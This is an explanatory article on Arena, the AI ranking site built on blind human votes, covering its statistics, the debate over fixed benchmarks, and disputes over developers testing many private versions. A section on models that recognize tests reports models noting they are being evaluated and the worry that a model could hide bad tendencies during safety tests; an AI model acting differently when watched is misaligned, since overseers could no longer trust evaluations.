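# Anastasios Angelopoulos's case for ranking AI models by live human votes instead of fixed tests

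## How Arena turns votes into a ranking

AI developers, their customers and researchers disagree about how to tell which of two AI models is better. One approach is to ask every model the same questions and count the right answers. Another is to let members of the public ask whatever they like, show them answers from two unnamed models, and rank the models by the votes. The best-known site for this kind of voting is Arena, which began in 2023 as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. Anastasios Angelopoulos, the statistician who runs it, argues that the votes measure things that prepared questions cannot.

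A fixed test, which researchers usually call a static benchmark, is a set of questions and a scoring rule that its makers choose in advance and apply to every model. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right.

Fixed tests have two well-known weaknesses, contamination and saturation. A test is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data. For example, if someone posts the questions and answers on a forum and a developer's web crawler copies the page into the training data, the model may reproduce the answers from memory, which raises its score without improving its ability. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can't be used to tell them apart. If three models get 97, 98 and 98 questions right out of 100, and the answer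 key contains a couple of mistakes, nobody can tell from the scores which model is best.

In early 2023 the Berkeley students' group, LMSYS, built a chatbot called Vicuna by training Meta's Llama model further on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. Wei-Lin Chiang, one of the students, recalled in Latent Space's *In the Arena*, a 2024 podcast interview, that they had no good way to show it was better than its rivals. Much of what people ask of a chatbot, such as drafting an email or a story, has no correct answer to check against. People also find it much easier to say which of two such texts they prefer than to give one an absolute mark. So the group built a page that showed two models side by side, and soon afterwards removed the names and let visitors vote.

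### A battle, step by step

In an Arena comparison, called a battle, a visitor writes a prompt on any subject. The platform picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both before voting. As Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) explain in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, the site has four voting buttons, so a visitor can choose either model, call a tie or mark the pair "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. If the visitor then keeps chatting, the site draws a new pair for the next answer, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*.

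Arena keeps models anonymous in battles so that people don't vote based on reputation. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous affect the official ranking. People can also compare two models they choose by name, or chat with a single model, but neither affects the leaderboard. Some models in battles have code names because developers test unreleased versions on the site before choosing one to publish. This private testing has drawn the most serious complaints about the ranking.

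Angelopoulos told Latent Space that most visitors came to use the models for free, and that some stayed to vote because they were enthusiasts or liked the game. "We represent the people that come and vote," he said. He did not present these voters as a sample of the public.

### From votes to scores

Models enter and leave the site at different times and meet different opponents, so ranking them by raw percentage of wins would favor those that faced weak opponents. LMSYS at first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game, so the ratings depend partly on the order of the games. In December 2023, with about 130,000 votes on more than 40 models, the group replaced Elo with the Bradley-Terry model. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the change made the ratings much more stable and gave precise confidence intervals. Many people still say "Arena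 Elo" out of habit.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each AI model a single number, its Arena score, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If R_A and R_B are the scores of models A and B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. One divided by 1.56 gives 0.64, so the formula predicts that A will win about 64% of the votes. The predicted share is about 51.4% for a lead of 10 points, 57% for 50 points, and 91% for 400 points. Readers of the leaderboard can easily overrate small gaps, since a model 50 points above another still loses about 43% of the votes.

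The formula covers only wins and losses, but the site has four buttons. The usual convention, in chess and elsewhere, counts a draw as half a win for each side. Under that convention, the 64% is A's wins plus half of its draws.

Arena uses the formula in reverse to calculate scores from votes. Angelopoulos described the calculation to Latent Space as a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting an outcome that can go one of two ways. Each vote is a row of data recording which two models met and which one won. The regression finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable. With only two models, if A wins 640 votes out of 1,000, the best-fitting gap is 100 points. With hundreds of models, the scores have to fit all the pairings at once, which lets Arena compare models that have seldom or never met. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula puts A 200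 points ahead of C and predicts that A would beat C about 76% of the time.

That inference holds only if one number per model is enough. It isn't enough if A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A, or if A is better at programming and B at poetry. Arena handles the second case by sorting the same votes into categories, such as coding, mathematics and hard prompts, and fitting a separate ranking for each. It can also add terms to the regression, as it does in style control, which corrects for the influence of length and formatting on voters.

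Only differences between scores have meaning. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would leave each predicted probability unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary, and a score of 1,500 alone doesn't show how good a model's answers are. Scores also have no upper limit. When OpenAI's o1 model opened a large gap over its rivals in 2024, Angelopoulos took this as a sign that the ranking had not saturated. Some people had begun to suspect that it had when a group of models sat close together at the top.

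There is good evidence that voters' comparisons of models are more stable over time than their absolute judgments. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million blind votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17.1%. The increase also appeared when they followed the same voter over time, so it came at least partly from people becoming harder to please, not merely from a change in who was voting. Yet during 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Voters' rising standards would therefore have lowered the scores of unchanged models in a ranking based on satisfaction, but not in one based on preference. However, a model can rank high even if voters found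 its answers poor, provided they found the other models' answers poorer.

Arena publishes each score with a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation in the votes it received. If Arena repeatedly collected a fresh batch of votes and recomputed the interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score that an unlimited supply of such votes would give. The interval narrows slowly as votes accumulate. In the two-model example, if A wins 640 of 1,000 votes, the interval for its lead runs from about 78 to 123 points. If A wins 6,400 of 10,000, it runs from about 93 to 107.

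These intervals decide which models count as tied. Since November 2025 Arena has given each model a raw rank, which simply follows the order of the scores, and a rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst rank that the intervals allow. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches higher than the bottom of its own. Three invented models show how this works:

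| Model | Score | 95% interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1500 | 1494 to 1506 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Y | 1492 | 1487 to 1497 | 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Z | 1470 | 1465 to 1475 | 3 | 3 |

X has the higher score, but its interval overlaps Y's, so either could be first. Arena treats models as tied when their rank spreads overlap, so X and Y are tied, even though X would be the winner in a headline. Z is third whichever of them is first.

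LMArena, as the company was then called, released the code for all this as a free software package, including a reweighting step meant to treat models with few battles fairly. Outsiders can check the arithmetic by running the code on the samples of votes that the company also publishes. The intervals, however, cover only chance variation in the votes. If voters reward the wrong qualities, or if a developer finds a way to gain an unfair advantage, more votes will produce a narrower interval around a misleading score.

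### Angelopoulos and the company

Angelopoulos studied electrical engineering at Stanford and then took a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley under Michael I. Jordan and Jitendra Malik. According to HumanX's *Anastasios Angelopoulos*, his research concerned model evaluation, statistical inference and reliability guarantees for "black-box" AI models, meaning models whose inner workings the statistician does not need to know. He joined the student project to handle its statistics a couple of months after its launch in 2023, when visits had fallen off and, by his own account, its future did not look promising. He co-wrote *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that set out the method and drew on about 240,000 votes.

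The project incorporated in April 2025, with Angelopoulos as chief executive. His co-founders were Chiang and Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the data company Databricks, who had supervised Angelopoulos's postdoctoral work. The site, originally called Chatbot Arena, had by then been renamed LMArena, and it became Arena in January 2026. In June 2026, Angelopoulos reported in *$100M in eight months* that the site had collected more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, and had over 10 million visitors a month.

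Arena raised $100 million in May 2025 and $150 million in January 2026, the latter at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). In October 2026 it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Alongside that round, it released an Alignment Index, which measures how far AI departs from human values in everyday use.

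Angelopoulos has a direct commercial interest in his argument. Arena ranks AI developers' models, and those developers are among its paying customers. Since September 2025 it has sold them, and other businesses, detailed analyses of how models perform with its users, and by June 2026 this service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) adds that customers pay for what they use, so the income does not recur automatically as a subscription would. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, an investor research report, likens the business to Nielsen, which measures television audiences and sells the results to the industry whose programmes it rates. Arena has a reason to keep its ranking honest, because a ranking nobody trusted would be worth little to any buyer. But a developer unhappy with its rank may also be a large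 customer, and can cut its spending at short notice. In 2024, while Arena was still an academic project, Angelopoulos told Latent Space that its lack of a profit motive was one reason to trust it: "We're not like trying to make a buck." When it became a company, LMArena promised instead that commercial sustainability "should never come at the cost of community trust or great science".

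## Angelopoulos's case against fixed tests, and the case for them

Angelopoulos has made most of his case against fixed tests in interviews. In 2024 he argued mainly that prepared questions cannot cover what people use AI for. By 2026 he was putting more weight on the claim that a developer can train a model for a fixed test but not for Arena.

### Questions without an answer key

Angelopoulos told Latent Space in 2024 that fixed tests fall short because "you cannot pre-annotate all the outputs of a generative model". A test writer can mark the correct option in a multiple-choice question once and use it to grade every model. But each model asked for a short story writes a new one, and the grades people gave to older models' stories don't carry over to it. Chiang and colleagues made a similar point in their paper that year, writing that for many complex tasks a definitive right answer is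 "sometimes unattainable".

One response is to write many narrow tests. Angelopoulos accepted that a good test of historical facts shows whether a model knows them. "We can build 50 of them," he said, and so measure 50 abilities, but he thought people's uses of AI were too broad and too subjective for any such list to cover. He did not call the task impossible, saying instead that "at least we don't see a way". He also said that Arena was not "uniformly better than all other benchmarks" and that it measured "a different kind of performance".

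Another response is to have an AI model do the grading, since it can grade new answers without an answer key. Angelopoulos's own group built MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions with an AI judge, and then Arena-Hard, which takes its questions from prompts that people had typed into Arena. But an AI judge's preferences can differ from people's. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than humans did.

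### New prompts every day

Angelopoulos's second argument is that fixed tests become contaminated. "Once you see the set of questions once, the second time it's meaningless," he said in a 2026 interview, Frontier Systems' *Anastasios Angelopoulos of Arena*. As an example, he described a model from a famous company that did well on benchmarks but returned an empty file when a user asked it to build a website. He argued that memorizing old questions doesn't help on Arena because people keep bringing new ones. In June 2026 he said that about 80% of each day's queries were net-new.

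That share depends on what counts as new. Arena explained its method in April 2025, in *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*, which covered 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. The method works as follows:

- A language model converts each prompt into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning.
- For each prompt, Arena computes the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of every prompt from earlier days. The similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common.
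- If the highest of these similarities is 0.7 or more, the prompt is a duplicate. Otherwise it is new.

Arena's staff chose the threshold of 0.7 after reading pairs of prompts and judging which ones meant the same thing. A higher threshold would make more prompts count as new. At 0.7, about 75% of each day's prompts counted as new, and the share settled between 70% and 80% as the archive grew. Fewer than 1% of prompts matched a question in a popular benchmark, so memorizing those benchmarks would have helped a model little on Arena.

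The duplicates were mostly trivial. About 2.1% of all prompts were a version of "hi", and Arena removes the extra copies before it computes the ranking. Others were favorite trick questions, such as how many r's are in "strawberry", which people tend to ask when a new model comes out. The share of new prompts fell sharply in the week of August 8, 2024, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, so prompts were least fresh when a new model was collecting its first votes.

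A hypothetical example shows how much duplicate prompts could matter. Suppose two models are equally good on new prompts, which make up 75% of the total, but one has learned good answers to the duplicates and wins 70% of those battles. It then wins 55% of all battles, a lead of about 35 points on Arena's scale. The effect can be much larger on a fixed test. If a model can solve 60% of the questions without memorizing answers, but has memorized the answers to half of the test, it scores 80%.

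Angelopoulos's language about overfitting has become stronger. Overfitting here means tuning a model to a particular test so that its score exceeds its real ability. In May 2025, *Beyond Leaderboards* (Midha, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) listed "building immunity to overfitting" among the topics of a podcast by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in Arena. The hosts of a second Latent Space interview, recorded in December 2025, described his vision of the platform as "constantly fresh, immune to overfitting" in the notes to Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*. In the 2026 interview, he told Frontier Systems that Arena does not have the overfitting problem: "It just formally does not, like provably does not."

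The standard proof he had in mind shows that if test questions are independent random draws from some population of questions, and the model has not seen them, then its average result on them is an unbiased estimate of its average result on the whole population. He described Arena's prompts as "new IID samples from a distribution" (independent and identically distributed), and added that the distribution "is actually changing". But samples from a changing distribution are not identically distributed, and roughly a quarter of the prompts in Arena's own study were not new. He can fairly claim only that a developer can't get far on Arena by memorizing questions. The developer can still train a model on the kinds of prompt that Arena's visitors write and the kinds of answer they like.

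He came close to saying this himself. He told the same interviewers that whether Arena is "the right metric" mattered more than whether people can game it. He thought reasonable people could disagree about that, because a given reader's tasks may differ from those of Arena's users. He called the votes one view of what a model can do and said that other signals were possible. His claims about overfitting had grown stronger since 2024, but he was about as modest as before about what the votes measure.

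### A scale with no maximum

Fixed tests saturate because no model can score above 100%. Angelopoulos said in 2024 that Arena has no such limit because it only compares models: "There's no absolute number. There's no maximum ELO." His example was the clear lead of OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Its gains were largest in mathematics and other technical categories. Angelopoulos had also tested it on theorems of his own that had never been public, and it proved them. A more recent example is Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), on which Claude Fable 5.2 led the second-placed model by 107 points on November 22, though Arena builds that index from sessions with AI agents rather than from battles.

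The o1 episode shows that a much better model can still pull ahead, but voters may not notice every real improvement. When they can't tell two models' answers apart, they call a tie or guess, so the models end up with nearly the same score however different they are. Suppose model A's answer is always better than model B's, but voters notice this in only one battle out of ten and guess in the rest. A then wins 55% of the votes and leads by about 35 points. If they notice in one battle out of fifty, A wins 51% and leads by about 7 points. Distinguishing the first lead from zero with 95% confidence takes about 400 votes, while the second takes about 9,600. A live ranking can therefore get worse at separating the top models, much as a fixed test does, except that its scores bunch together instead of hitting a limit.

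Arena's remedy, like that of test makers, is to look for harder questions. In December 2025 it published an analysis of expert-level prompts, which it called "a great way to differentiate between frontier models".

Two studies of Arena's votes are relevant to how well voters can tell models apart. Chen and colleagues found that voters were becoming harder to please. Of the 2,231 pairs of unchanged models in their sample, 14 were compared often in both 2023 and 2024. In all 14, the share of "both are bad" votes rose, on average from 15.5% to 23.3%. Newcomers also became stricter. A person's first vote was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later it was cast.

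The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner, which fell by 1.62 points a month for the same pair of models, while ties hardly changed. If voters had been losing the ability to tell the answers apart, ties and wins for the weaker model would probably have become more common. Neither did in 2024, when the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed at about 66.5%. That share had fallen by as much as 9.4 points during 2023, when there were few votes on a small set of models. On the whole, the study supports Angelopoulos's preference for comparisons. But battles between a given pair became less informative because fewer of them produced a winner. The votes also end in August 2024, so they can't show whether visitors can tell apart the best models of late 2026.

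The other study is about models that resemble each other. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, asked whether one score per model gives the right odds when, for example, a new version of a model meets the old one. Using about 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024, they added a multiplier k to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−k(R_A − R_B)/400))

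For unrelated models they set k to 1, which gives the usual formula. If k is above 1, votes between two models are more lopsided than their scores imply. Leaving out ties, they estimated k at 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes of one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same developer. With k at 1.37, a 100-point lead has the effect of a 137-point lead, so the leader wins 69% of the votes instead of 64%. For example, the 70B version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the much smaller 8B version in 64.7% of the 7,797 votes that picked a winner, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

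Bakshi and colleagues explain this with an old idea from the theory of choice. When two options are nearly identical, people compare them on the few details that differ, so a small advantage is easy to see. When the options are very different, the choice is more a matter of taste. Voters also declined to pick a winner more often when the models were related, in 44% of votes between two versions of one model and 35% of votes between unrelated models. But when they did pick a winner between near-copies, they agreed more than the scores predicted.

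The effect was smaller when the researchers counted a tie as half a win for each side, as Arena does, with multipliers of 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. Results from a smaller 2025 sample were in the same direction but did not establish the effect for each kind of pair separately. Correcting for the effect hardly changed the ranking order. For a developer who wants to know whether its new version is better than the old one, direct votes between the two are a better guide than the difference between their scores.

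### Models that recognize a test

Arena made another argument in its statement on its October 2026 funding round, speaking as a company and not for Angelopoulos personally. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena said that fixed tests stop working once a model discovers it is being tested. According to a second Chinese report, 杨's *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资* (2026), Arena said that the tests fail once models adapt to them, which is closer to the older complaint about contamination.

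There is good evidence that models recognize tests. In its April 2026 safety report, quoted in *AI Benchmarks Are Starting to Look Like Emissions Tests*, Meta said that in 19.8% of public benchmark samples, its model Muse Spark wrote that it was probably in a test. Anthropic found that its Mythos model mentioned being in a test more often than earlier Claude models did, according to The Information. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* explains the worry that a model with bad tendencies could hide them during a safety test and show them later.

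This objection is stronger against tests of behavior than against tests of ability, because a model that recognizes a test of honesty can be honest just for the test, but it still has to solve the problems on a mathematics exam it recognizes. Arena made the argument while launching a ranking of how well AI agents behave, which is where the argument is strongest. Meta's figures suggest that tests less familiar to the model may largely avoid the problem without live voting, since Muse Spark mentioned a test in only 2.0% of samples on the company's internal evaluations. Live prompts don't avoid the problem entirely, because a visitor who asks how many r's there are in "strawberry" is plainly testing the model, and a model could learn to recognize that.

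### What fixed tests do better

A fixed test lets researchers give the same questions to models from 2023 and 2026, and it lets anyone repeat the measurement. Clémentine Fourrier, of the AI company Hugging Face, objected that arenas don't allow this. As Latent Space summarized her view, nobody knows who voted for what, the same person might judge the same two answers differently on another day, and people might ask better models harder questions. The last problem is smaller in battles, because both models get the same prompt and the visitor doesn't know their names. But the mix of prompts does change when a new model arrives, as the burst of trick questions in August 2024 showed.

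The founders replied to this kind of objection in March 2026, in the Equity podcast episode *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* (2026). They compared the ranking to an A/B test, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors. Individual responses vary, but the average becomes stable as more responses come in. That is a fair answer to whether a second large batch of votes from the same period would give a similar ranking. It doesn't help someone who wants to repeat the measurement years later, because the voters of early 2024 are no longer available and today's are harder to please.

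Chen and colleagues corrected for voters' changing standards by using votes on other unchanged models to estimate how much stricter voters had become each month. Subtracting this estimate from the votes on the model being measured cut the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points to 0.19. A voting site therefore needs unchanged models as a reference to measure whether answers are becoming acceptable, and not only which of two is better.

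Fixed tests are also cheaper than live voting, as Arena's co-founder Wei-Lin Chiang acknowledged to Latent Space in 2024. He said developers "need static benchmark to track where they are" while they build a model. A team training a model may want to check dozens of intermediate versions. A fixed test can score each one within hours, while Arena would have to collect hundreds or thousands of votes on each. This is partly why Chiang and his colleagues built MT-Bench and Arena-Hard.

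Fixed tests also suit questions that have right answers, such as whether a program passes its checks, because voters' opinions don't change the result. Angelopoulos accepted in the same interview that for less subjective tasks human preference was "not the only signal that you would want to measure", and said he would like Arena to run the code that models wrote so that users could see if it worked.

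Test makers have their own defenses against contamination. *Measuring what Matters (2025)*, a study of how well benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, recommends preparing for it. Test makers can keep the questions private, so that web crawlers can't find them. But then outsiders can't check the questions for mistakes, and the developer may still see them when the tester sends them to its model. Test makers can also keep replacing the questions. The Dynabench project, which began before Arena, asks people to write questions that current models get wrong, and collects new ones as the models improve. Both methods prevent most memorization while keeping an answer key, so voting isn't the only way to get the benefit of new questions.

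Good replacements are hard to write, though. Lambert (2026) observed in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers have a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than anyone has of how to create meaningful benchmarks for the most advanced models.

Long tasks are a problem for live voting, because a visitor can't properly check a day's worth of skilled work before voting. Angelopoulos expects long-running agents to become the central unit of work, and he told Frontier Systems that the right way to evaluate them was "unknown, never been built". In June 2026 Arena launched a separate ranking for agents, based on how users respond to one agent over a whole session. Arena reported that the ranking recorded 160,480 tasks in one week, and that the largest group was writing code.

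## Whether developers and voters can distort the ranking

### Picking the best of several versions

Developers often test several versions of a new model on Arena under code names and publish only one of them. In 2024, after OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini came second on the leaderboard, Latent Space put the objection to Angelopoulos that a developer could enter five versions, see which scored best, and release that one.

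Angelopoulos agreed that choosing the highest-scoring of several versions overstates its strength, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse. Each score reflects both ability and luck, and the version with the highest score is more likely to have had good luck than bad. But he gave three reasons not to worry much. In Arena's simulations with five versions, the effect was "just not huge". Arena could also widen its confidence intervals to account for the number of versions tried. Finally, votes keep coming in after the release and eventually outnumber the ones that influenced the choice, so the score falls back to where it should be.

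When several versions are equally good, the one with the highest score looks stronger than it is. Suppose there are five versions and each score has a standard error of 5 points, meaning luck typically moves it about 5 points up or down. A standard error that small takes about 4,800 votes per version against equal opponents, ignoring ties. The largest of five such errors averages 1.16 standard errors above zero, so the winner looks about 6 points too strong. With 27 versions, the average is 2.0 standard errors, or 10 points.

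A model with a 10-point lead over another wins only 51.4% of the votes between them, but 10 points can move a model several places on the leaderboard. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the top model beat the 20th in just 58% of their battles. That is a lead of about 56 points, or roughly 3 points per place.

The correction Angelopoulos described for the intervals is called the Bonferroni correction. If a developer tries five versions, Arena would divide a 95% interval's 5% chance of error by five and give each version a 99% interval. The chance that any of the five intervals misses its version's true score is then at most 5%, so the same limit applies to the published interval, whichever version the developer picks. With a standard error of 5 points, the interval would grow from 9.8 points on each side of the score to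 12.9, or to about 15.6 for 27 versions. Angelopoulos said that Arena did not make this correction at the time. Even with it, the score in the middle of the interval would still be too high.

His third point is also sound, but fresh votes reduce an inflated score only gradually, so the excess is largest on the day the developer announces the result. If Arena keeps the test votes in its calculation, an excess of 10 points falls to 5 once there are as many fresh votes as test votes, and to 1 once there are nine times as many.

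### The Leaderboard Illusion and Arena's reply

In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published the strongest criticism of private testing, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they acknowledged this. They analyzed about 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the data came from Arena's public records, but they also collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 to find unreleased models. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google. Meta's count rose to 43 when they included Arena's separate leaderboard for images.

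In its published response, Arena did not dispute the count of 27. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine versions since January, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. That is a good answer to the charge that the rules favored particular companies, but a weaker one to the charge that some developers didn't know what the rules allowed. Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic laboratories, and they had learned only after asking Arena about something else that others were testing several versions at once.

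The two sides also disagreed about how much a developer gains. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of versions with an average score of 1200 and recorded the best score as the number of versions grew. Their paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary box, but about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. Arena objected that the gain depended on how widely the simulated scores varied, and that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as votes accumulate. The arithmetic above gives about 14 points for 50 equally good versions with 3,000 votes each, and somewhat less if some votes are ties, so Arena's figure is plausible for such versions.

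Singh and colleagues also tested this on the live site by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals, about 20 points on each side, overlapped. A 17-point difference between identical models is indeed ordinary luck with so few votes, but a developer who can publish the higher-scoring copy still gains four places. In a second trial, two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Those intervals only just overlapped, so part of the difference was probably real.

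The other complaints concern how often Arena shows each model and who gets the data:

- **Sampling.** On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Arena answered that it deliberately shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because visitors prefer them.
- **Removal.** Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, though Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. This had happened to 80% of proprietary models and to 88% of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly.
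- **Shares of the data.** They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, against 29.7% for 83 open-weight models together and 8.9% for 41 models that were fully open-source. Arena objected that a figure of 8.8% for open models left out open-weight ones such as Llama, and that the true share was 40.9%. But the paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so the figures nearly agree and the dispute is mostly about labels.

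Removing a model can change the ranking, because the retired model keeps the results it earned on older prompts while its rivals face newer ones. Singh and colleagues simulated four invented models with a changing mix of tasks, and got a different order when they removed one model halfway through. The simulation shows that this can happen, but doesn't measure how large the effect is on Arena.

Access to Arena data matters because developers can train on it. A company that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt users send to the model, but a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers can request only 20% of the data from its battles. Testing more versions also brings in more prompts. When Cohere went from one version to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

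To estimate how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the 500 questions of Arena-Hard, using an AI judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. The total relative increase was 112%, the figure reported in the paper's abstract. Scores on MMLU did not improve (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%).

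Arena correctly replied that this experiment did not measure a gain on Arena, since no people voted. But Arena-Hard's questions come from Arena, and Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between its results and Arena's ranking. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena's data helps models answer the kinds of prompts people type there, but not academic questions. No one knows how many points such training would add to an Arena score.

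Angelopoulos returned to the dispute in his second Latent Space interview, published in January 2026. The hosts wrote in their notes that Arena's response "demolished" the paper's claims. They mentioned the sampling of open and closed models and added that the community loves testing unreleased models under code names. Angelopoulos also maintained that developers cannot pay to be added to the public leaderboard or removed from it. These replies deal with fairness and with errors in the paper, and don't change the fact that a developer could try 27 versions and publish one.

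Arena said it would mark retired models and state explicitly that every developer may test several versions. It had been publishing a model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. Now, if a developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, Arena would label the score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release.

That rule helps, but it leaves some luck in the scores. At 2,000 votes the standard error is nearly 8 points, so the best of 27 equal versions scores about 16 points too high, and 2,000 more votes would cut that excess to about 8. A developer that tested exactly 10 versions would expect an excess of about 12 points and get no label. Singh and colleagues had wanted to go further, by limiting private versions, for example to three at a time, and permanently publishing every version's score. If all the scores were public,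 anyone could work out how much luck the selection had added.

Hays and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't need a limit. They studied developers who openly enter near-identical copies of one model, each of which gives the developer another chance at a high score by luck. Under their rule, the developer must rank its own models in advance. If the votes put them in a different order, all the models whose order was wrong get the lowest of their scores. Suppose a developer ranks copy A above copy B. If A scores 1506 and B scores 1496, A keeps its 1506. If A scores 1496 and B scores 1506, both get 1496. Either way, the developer's best score is the one A earned, so it gains nothing from entering B.

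### Llama 4 and training for votes

In April 2025 Meta announced that Maverick, one of its Llama 4 models, ranked second on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026), a blog post, Meta's materials described the version on Arena as an "experimental chat version" that was "optimized for conversationality". People who compared the two versions found that the one on Arena wrote longer answers with more emojis than the one developers could download. When Arena ranked the downloadable version later that month, it came 32nd.

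Luck alone can't explain a difference of 30 places. The best of 27 equally good versions would gain only 10 to 16 points from luck, or a few places if models were spaced about as they were in 2026. Most of the difference must have come from how Meta trained the version it entered. The episode is also hard to reconcile with Arena's statement, in its response to Singh and colleagues, that it had always published results only for publicly available models.

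Choosing among versions therefore has two effects, and Angelopoulos's defense deals with only one of them. Suppose five versions have true scores that typically lie 10 points above or below their average, and luck adds an error of about 5 points to each. On average, the version with the highest measured score will look about 13 points better than the average version, and about 10.4 of those points will be real and 2.6 luck. New votes will remove the 2.6 points and leave the 10.4. The real part can come from better answers or from a style that Arena's voters happen to like, and the votes alone don't show which.

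Arena regards the real part of the gain as a benefit. It wrote that any sizable gain "has to come from substantial model improvements", and that helping developers find their best models is good. That is true if the best model is the one Arena's visitors prefer. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, called picking the highest scorer from dozens of versions "a classic example of gaming a leaderboard", because voters' preferences may have little to do with a model's quality.

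Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analyzed why developers keep training for rankings. In their mathematical model, each developer has a model of true quality θ and can spend effort e on training for one particular test. The score v(θ, e) rises with both, and each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. Developers are rewarded for their rank, so the developer in place r will try to overtake the one above if

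c(e_r) < R_(r−1) − R_r

where e_r is the effort needed to overtake, c(e_r) is its cost, and the right-hand side is the extra reward for moving up one place.

They then looked for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no developer would gain by changing its effort alone. The only possible equilibrium is one in which nobody trains for the test. The developer in last place gains nothing from effort that doesn't move it up, so it stops. The next one up then has no one to stay ahead of, so it stops too, and so on to the top. But if the inequality holds for even one pair of neighbors in the ranking, someone has a reason to start again, so there is no equilibrium. This is most likely when scores are close together, as they are at the top of Arena.

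Their analysis covers fixed tests and leaves out random error, so it applies to live votes only by analogy. Still, it shows the limit of Angelopoulos's argument. More votes give a more precise estimate of v, the score after any special training, but no separate information about θ. However, the analysis doesn't support the idea that a leaderboard will settle into a stable but wrong order, because if the competition did settle, the models would be in order of quality.

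Chen, Zhang and Hardt recommend training every model on the same small set of test-like examples before scoring it, so that a developer gains little by having done so already. In their example, with five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model and a test of common sense, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking. After all five had received 3,000 steps of the same training, changing the ranking took at least 384,668 extra steps. Arena could not easily use this method, because companies like OpenAI and Google don't hand over their models for others to train.

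Training for votes may also make models more alike. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) cites theoretical work by Donahue and Raghavan in which ranking by plain win rate can push developers toward similar products, while some weighted win rates encourage them to specialize.

### How few votes can change the top ranks

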